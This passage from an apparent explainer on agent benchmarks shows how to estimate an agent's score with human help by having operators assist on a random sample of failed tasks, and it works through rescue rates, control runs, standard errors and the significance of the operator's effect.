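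More rounds of feedback might help agents complete more jobs. Yi and colleagues fitted a curve to their results and estimated that completion rates would level off at 57%, because some jobs need tools or data that the agents don't have. The curve has three adjustable values and only three data points, so very different ceilings could fit almost as well.

### Helping with a random sample of failures

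Evaluators can still use a human operator but reduce the work by limiting help to a small random sample of failed tasks. They first run the whole benchmark without help, then have operators help with new runs of the sampled tasks. They use the share that succeed to estimate what share of all the failures would have succeeded with help.

Suppose an agent solves 300 of 500 tasks alone. The evaluators pick 40 of the 200 failures at random and run them again with an operator, and 10 succeed. That is a rescue rate of 25%, so help would rescue about 50 of the 200 failures. The estimated assisted score is

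(300 + 0.25 × 200) / 500 = 70%

The standard error of the rescue rate is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 40), or 6.8 percentage points. Failures make up 40% of the benchmark, so this adds 2.7 points of standard error to the overall score. The 95% interval extends about twice that far in either direction, from roughly 65% to 75%.

Sampling only the failures gives a much more precise estimate than helping with tasks chosen from the whole benchmark, because the evaluators already know which 300 tasks the agent solved. It also saves time. If operators watch ten two-hour runs at once and spend ten minutes helping with each, the 40 runs take about 15 hours, while all 500 tasks would take about 183 hours.

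The agent had just failed all 40 tasks and would pass some of them on a second attempt by luck alone, so the estimate of 70% does not show that help added ten points. As a control, the evaluators need to run the same 40 tasks again without help, using the same budget and time limit.

Suppose four of the 40 succeed in the control runs. A second attempt alone would then turn about 20 of the 200 failures into successes and raise the score to 64%. Of the ten-point increase, four points come from trying again and six from the operator.

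The estimate of six points is uncertain. Suppose that two of the 40 tasks succeeded both with and without help, eight only with help and two only without it. If help made no difference, each of the ten tasks with different outcomes would be equally likely to succeed only with help or only without it, and a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time. Forty tasks are enough to estimate the assisted score usefully, but too few to establish that the operator made a difference.

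Extra control runs need no operator, but they would reduce the uncertainty only slightly, since most of it comes from the 40 assisted runs. To halve the margin of error on the assisted score, operators would have to help with about 160 tasks (fewer if the evaluators care only about these particular 200 failures). Sampling therefore saves much operator time only when a rough estimate is enough.

Evaluators can make better use of the operators' time by scanning the logs first. If the scan finds signs of a CAPTCHA or crash in 80 of the 200 failures, they can sample more heavily from those 80 and weight each group in the estimate by its share of the failures. They should still include some of the other 120, because the scan may have missed obstacles. Evaluators can also save the state of each run and restart it just before the obstacle, so the operator doesn't have to wait for the agent to reach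 it again. The control run should then restart from the same point.

The interval of 65% to 75% covers only random variation in which failures were sampled and in how the runs went. It doesn't cover differences between operators, who may still disagree about which obstacles to clear. If two agents each have a margin of five points, the margin on their difference is about seven points, so a sample of 40 failures per agent would not distinguish agents whose assisted scores are 64% and 65.6%.
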